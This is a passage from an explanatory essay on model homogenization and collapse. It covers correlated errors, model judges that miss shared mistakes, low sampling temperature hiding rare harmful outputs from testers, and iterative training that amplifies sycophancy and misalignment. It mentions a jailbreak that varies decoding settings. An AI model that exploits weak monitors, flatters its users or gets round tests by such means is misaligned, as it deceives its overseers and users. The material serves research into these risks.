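Each firm does better with the tool, whatever the other does. But when both adopt it, each ends up slightly worse off than if both had kept their recruiters. The total is highest, at 85%, when one firm uses the tool and the other keeps its recruiters.

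The applicants can suffer as well. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues study "outcome homogenization", in which the same people get bad results from every system they encounter. If three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and their mistakes are independent, all three wrongly reject only one applicant in a thousand. If they share one model, that rises to one in ten. In tests on standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, while sharing a base model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it.

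In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

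Some of this agreement may come from the tests. Good models get most easy questions right, so a larger share of their apparent errors is on questions with misleading wording or a faulty answer key, which other good models "fail" in the same way. But Kim, Garg and colleagues also found correlated errors in a résumé-screening task, which is closer to a real decision.

The other study, *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues, used open-ended requests from real users. Individual models repeated themselves, and different models gave very similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly produced versions of two ideas, time as a river and time as a weaver. This agrees with what Wenger and Kenett found on creativity tests. Such similarity is weaker evidence of danger than the shared errors, because a common metaphor isn't a mistake.

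### How low temperature affects agreement between models

Similarity between models is different from low entropy within one model. Two models can each have zero entropy and never agree, if each always gives one answer and their answers differ. If two models instead choose evenly among the same hundred answers, their distributions are identical and have high entropy, but they give the same answer only 1% of the time.

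If two models give answer i probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$, they agree with probability

$$\sum_i p_i q_i$$

The table applies this to the earlier distribution, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The second model has the same distribution in one column and the reverse, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), in the other.

| Sampling | Same distribution | Reversed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 38% | 29% |
| T = 0.5 | 50% | 19% |
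| Greedy | 100% | 0% |

Sampling at a low temperature makes models agree more often when they have the same most likely answer, and less often when their most likely answers differ. It can therefore turn a shared tendency into a shared failure, but the tendency itself comes from training on the same data or on another model's answers. The worst case is a group of models trained on one pool of low-temperature text, because they learn the same most likely answers and the sampler then makes them give those answers even more often.

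In the closest experiment to this case, Hodel and West repeatedly retrained up to sixteen small models on their pooled output. When they used larger models and more data, the single-model loops deteriorated more and the advantage of having several models grew. As a human precedent for the danger, they cite uniform thinking in medicine, which prolonged the myth that sickle cell disease affects only Black Americans. This led to discrimination and reduced treatment options for everyone with the disease. But they also cite simulations of scientific communities in which success declines once researchers differ so much that they stop learning from one another.

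### Judges that share the model's mistakes

Developers increasingly use one model to grade another, because people can't read everything models write. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of questions and its judge is also wrong on 10%. If their mistakes are independent, the judge misses a tenth of the model's errors, so 1% of all answers are wrong and pass unnoticed. If the judge shares half of the model's mistakes, 5% do. The judge's accuracy is the same in both cases, so testing accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

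Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how much two models' mistakes overlap. More accurate models agree more often simply because they are both right, so the measure removes the agreement that their accuracies would produce by chance. In simplified form it is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models give the same answer and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models with the same accuracies would. For example, two independent models with 80% accuracy on four-option questions would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer another 1.3% of the time. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is 0.42. A value of zero would mean no more agreement than chance.

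Model judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for those models' capability. This extends an earlier finding that models rate their own writing more highly. In training, a stronger model gained more from a weaker model's labels when the two had learned different things. More capable models also made more similar mistakes, so the problem may grow as developers come to depend on model judges.

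There is good evidence that judges are lenient toward models similar to themselves, but it comes from released models that differ in many ways. It doesn't show how much of the similarity came from training on model-written text, let alone low-temperature text. Developers can reduce the problem by choosing judges whose errors differ from the model's or checking a sample of the judge's decisions by hand. Self-training can also make a model's most confident answers less reliable, which can weaken the common practice of using confidence as a check.

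### Rare behavior that tests do not show

Sampling at a low temperature can hide a problem from testers. Suppose whether an answer is harmful depends on a choice between two tokens, and the harmful token has a probability of 1 in 1,000 at T = 1. At T = 0.7, its probability drops to about 1 in 19,000. A tester who collects 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer at T = 1, but only a 5% chance at T = 0.7.

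This test is fair if the company also serves the model at T = 0.7, although a service that gave a million such answers a day would still produce about 50 harmful ones. It is misleading if users can raise the temperature, as many programming interfaces allow. *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023) raised the rate of harmful responses from open models from 0% to more than 95% by varying the decoding settings. Those models are now old, but the result is direct evidence that a test at default settings can miss dangerous behavior.

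Recursive training on low-temperature outputs makes the lower probability of rare answers part of the later model itself. A tester who samples that model at T = 1 sees what an ordinary user would see, and rare harmful answers have become rarer for both. But tempering alone never removes them completely, so a higher temperature or further training might bring them back. No published experiment appears to have tested how easily harmful behavior can be recovered after recursive training has made it rare.

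### Traits that pass from one model to the next

If a model flatters its users or gives harmful advice, training later models on its output might strengthen the tendency each time. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of this idea. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.

They gave models one of seven traits by training them on a small set of examples that another model had written:

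- "bliss", a mystical and emotionally effusive tone
- misalignment, for example advice to put an entire bonus into one startup
- hopelessness
- "lucky", a superstitious optimism
- sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear
- pessimism about Nvidia's stock
- misanthropy, or cynicism about human nature

Each model then produced the training data for the next one. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 100 for the strength of the trait and for coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than that of the first model given the trait.

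They tried three kinds of training. In the first, chat models were trained on their predecessors' answers to requests for advice. In the second, base models were trained on free-form documents, to imitate on a very small scale how model-written text on the web enters pretraining. The third was direct preference optimization (DPO), with the latest model's answers marked as better than the initial model's, as if users always preferred the newest version.

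| Training | Weights at the start of each round | What happened to the traits |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | Initial model's | Mostly persisted or faded |
| Documents | Initial model's | Amplified in 12 of 270 trials |
| DPO | Previous round's | Amplified over a wide range of settings |
| DPO | Initial model's | Mostly persisted or faded |

With chat answers, amplification depended on tiny details. The "lucky" trait grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples and each later round used 30 or 40 answers. With 26 examples, it nearly vanished by the sixth round. When Roe and colleagues repeated some of the amplified runs with new random seeds, sycophancy grew again in five of ten repeats and "lucky" in none of ten. Neither trait grew again when they also retrained the first model.

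Larger datasets preserved traits without strengthening them. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the bliss score stayed roughly level, and in some runs it lasted at least 20 rounds. Sampling noise partly explains why dataset size mattered. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a sample of 30 typically differs from one half by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in a sample of 1,000. Small samples can therefore make a trait more or less common by chance, much as they eliminate rare words.

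The results of the document runs were less fragile. Misalignment in Qwen3-32B grew when each round used 30 documents but not when it used 50. With 30 documents, it still grew after several changes to the learning rate and batch size, so the growth was probably not due to chance.

### Why preference training behaved differently

Continual preference training is the exception because every round pushes the model further from where it began. A simplified calculation, which is not from the study, shows why the starting weights matter so much. Let d be the trait's lead, meaning the amount by which its log-odds (the logarithm of its odds) in the latest model exceed those in the initial model. Suppose each round of training adds kd to whatever lead the starting weights already have, where k is larger when training is longer or stronger. After one more round, the lead is

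$$\text{weights carried over: } (1+k)\,d \qquad\qquad \text{weights reset: } k\,d$$

The trait grows for any positive k if weights are carried over, but only for k greater than 1 if they are reset. At k = 0.3, five rounds multiply the lead by 3.7 with carried-over weights and shrink it to about a quarter of one percent of its original size with reset weights. Roe and colleagues found one setting in which a trait grew despite resets. It combined a large dataset with a learning rate that never fell, both of which would raise k, but the trait stopped growing after the second round.

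Ordinary fine-tuning with carried-over weights did not reproduce the effect, so the preference pairs matter as well as the weights.

Amplification usually damaged the model. In the chat runs, "lucky" models ended up writing little except strings of lucky emojis. Misaligned models trained on documents produced short, repetitive insults. A developer would notice either failure before releasing the model. Under continual preference training, coherence scores often stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. This is the most worrying case because such a model can become more biased while still appearing to work.

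Under continual preference training, the spread of the model's predictions at first increased as the trait grew stronger, and dropped only in runs where coherence collapsed. A developer who watched only for falling entropy could therefore miss a growing trait.

The study tested each trait with only 12 questions and used small datasets. Its main experiments varied the amount of data and the training settings rather than the temperature. In theory, a low temperature should strengthen a tendency that already appears in most outputs and suppress one that appears in a minority of them. Roe and colleagues also cite earlier work that suggests the opposite of their finding: a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which a political bias grew as GPT-2 trained on its own articles, and a theoretical result by Ren and colleagues (2024) that repeated learning amplifies a model's existing biases.

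The practical risk depends on whether companies repeatedly update one model on user feedback. Resetting the weights is a simple defense, but it discards improvements from earlier rounds. Roe and colleagues also suggest that companies track traits that raters tend to reward, such as exaggerated positivity.

### Losing knowledge that people stop looking for

Even if models stay coherent, people who rely on them might lose touch with less common ideas. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates a community whose members can either pay full price to draw on the whole range of knowledge or pay less for AI answers that lie closer to the center of that range. What each person learns shapes what the public knows. In the default simulation, a 20% discount on AI left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount did.

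The 2.3 figure depends on the chosen settings and is not a forecast. The outcome also depends on whether people realize what they are missing. Unlike a model in a training loop, a person can seek out rare knowledge, and people in Peterson's model do so if they expect it to be worthwhile. But people who never encounter unusual ideas may wrongly conclude that those ideas have little value.

Some evidence supports the assumption that AI answers are narrower. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes a test of 27 models on 155 topics, with 200 differently worded prompts per topic. The researchers extracted about 70 million claims from the answers. Every model gave less varied information than a Google search, and even the most varied, GPT-5, fell short by at least 18.7%. The comparison covers the range of information available over many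 queries, so someone who reads only the first search result may learn no more than someone who reads one chatbot answer.

A narrow answer can also spread through human writers. Druck and Smith give the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best movies of all time and then writes an article about its list. AI detectors would not flag the article, because a person wrote it. Writers who consult the same top search results create a similar problem, but AI makes derivative articles cheaper to produce.

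### Losing the incentive to learn

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a different danger, which doesn't require AI answers to be narrow or wrong. Their economic model distinguishes general knowledge, such as how bonds work, from specific knowledge, such as how much risk one investor can accept. The argument has four steps:

1. A person who studies a problem learns about their own situation and also adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares.
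2. An AI system gives good advice about the person's situation, so studying becomes less worthwhile.
3. People study less, and the stock of general knowledge shrinks.
4. With less general knowledge to build on, studying becomes less rewarding still.

Each person is better off taking the advice, because losing their contribution to general knowledge mostly hurts other people. If the advice is accurate enough, the only stable outcome is one with no general knowledge. At lower accuracy, a society can end up with either plenty of general knowledge or none, depending on where it starts. The loss could therefore be hard to reverse, because making the AI somewhat less accurate again would not by itself rebuild what people had forgotten.

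*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that this collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs. The model also assumes that people can't easily acquire one kind of knowledge without the other, and that AI can't fully replace human discovery. When Acemoglu and colleagues allow AI to produce some general knowledge, the stock still falls but no longer reaches zero.

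They cite falling activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow and on parts of Wikipedia as signs that people contribute less when AI can answer their questions. This supports one step of the argument, but it doesn't show that total knowledge is shrinking, because people may be learning and sharing elsewhere.

Their proposed remedies follow from the mechanism. In their model, better ways of pooling human knowledge always help, and deliberately making AI advice less precise can preserve people's incentive to learn. More random sampling would not replace these remedies, because it would make advice vary without giving people a reason to study.

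Other theoretical work addresses model collapse directly. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) treats AI use as a social dilemma. Delegating a task to AI can benefit each person in the short term, but widespread use fills the training data with model output and makes later models worse. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) also includes models that copy other models. It builds on Rogers' paradox, from the study of cultural evolution. Copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself, but as more people copy, fewer check the information against the world, so copying may leave the group no better off on average.

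### Beliefs that reinforce themselves

Qiu and colleagues (2025) propose the lock-in hypothesis, in which models learn people's beliefs from text, people absorb those beliefs from the models, and later models learn them again from what people write. This loop could reduce the diversity of opinion and entrench false beliefs.

A simple case shows what the loop requires. Suppose everyone gives a claim a 60% chance of being true, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. A model trained on their writing gives it 60% as well. If people treat the model's answer as new evidence and give it a weight w compared with their own view, their odds become

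$$1.5^{\,1+w}$$

The next model learns the new odds, and the process repeats. This is the tempering formula again, with T = 1/(1 + w). A weight of 0.11 corresponds to T = 0.9. After ten rounds everyone is 76% confident, although no one has learned anything about the claim, because they have counted repetitions of their own opinion as independent support.

The loop stops if people discount model outputs that repeat their own views. Regular contact with outside facts also limits it, much as fresh human text limits how far a model narrows. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for questions that experience rarely settles, such as those about politics or values.

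Qiu and colleagues tested the idea with simulated conversations and with records of how people used GPT models. They found lasting drops in the diversity of users' messages after new versions came out. But a new version can also attract different users or encourage different tasks, so these drops are suggestive evidence at best. As Roe and colleagues point out, the simulations adjusted beliefs through the prompt text rather than by retraining, so they leave out part of the proposed loop.

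### When low diversity makes a model safer

Some loss of variety is desirable. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer. If it refuses 99.99% of the time, the chance is 1%. On requests like this, developers want the model's output to have as little entropy as possible.

A predictable model is also easier to test. If a model's answers to a prompt vary, a tester needs about 3,000 answers without a failure to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would fail. With greedy decoding, a single answer largely shows what the model will do with that exact prompt. It doesn't show how the model will respond to other prompts, so the tester should use the time saved to try more of them.

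Losing diversity can also remove mistakes. On some tasks that Karouzos and colleagues examined, much of the diversity that Olmo 3 lost in post-training consisted of wrong answers. A low temperature suppresses rare insults and false claims as much as rare insights. A shared weakness has an advantage too, because a developer who finds it in one model knows where to look in the others.

A general measure of diversity can't distinguish a model that lost half its entropy by consistently refusing dangerous requests from one that lost half by forgetting minority viewpoints.

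### How much could be restored

Lost diversity in a model is usually recoverable. Developers can keep old weights and human text, including web archives from before ChatGPT, and train again. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* supports keeping the original data as synthetic data accumulates. The original material is then still available, even if a model trained on both kinds of data samples it too rarely. Retraining a large model is expensive, and someone has to notice the loss first, but neither makes the harm permanent.

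Archives don't contain discoveries that people have not yet written down, and they preserve skills poorly if no one practices them. Peterson points out that the Romans' recipe for concrete was lost. If doctors stopped learning to make difficult diagnoses because AI usually made them well enough, fixing the model with better training data could take much less time than training new doctors to make those diagnoses.
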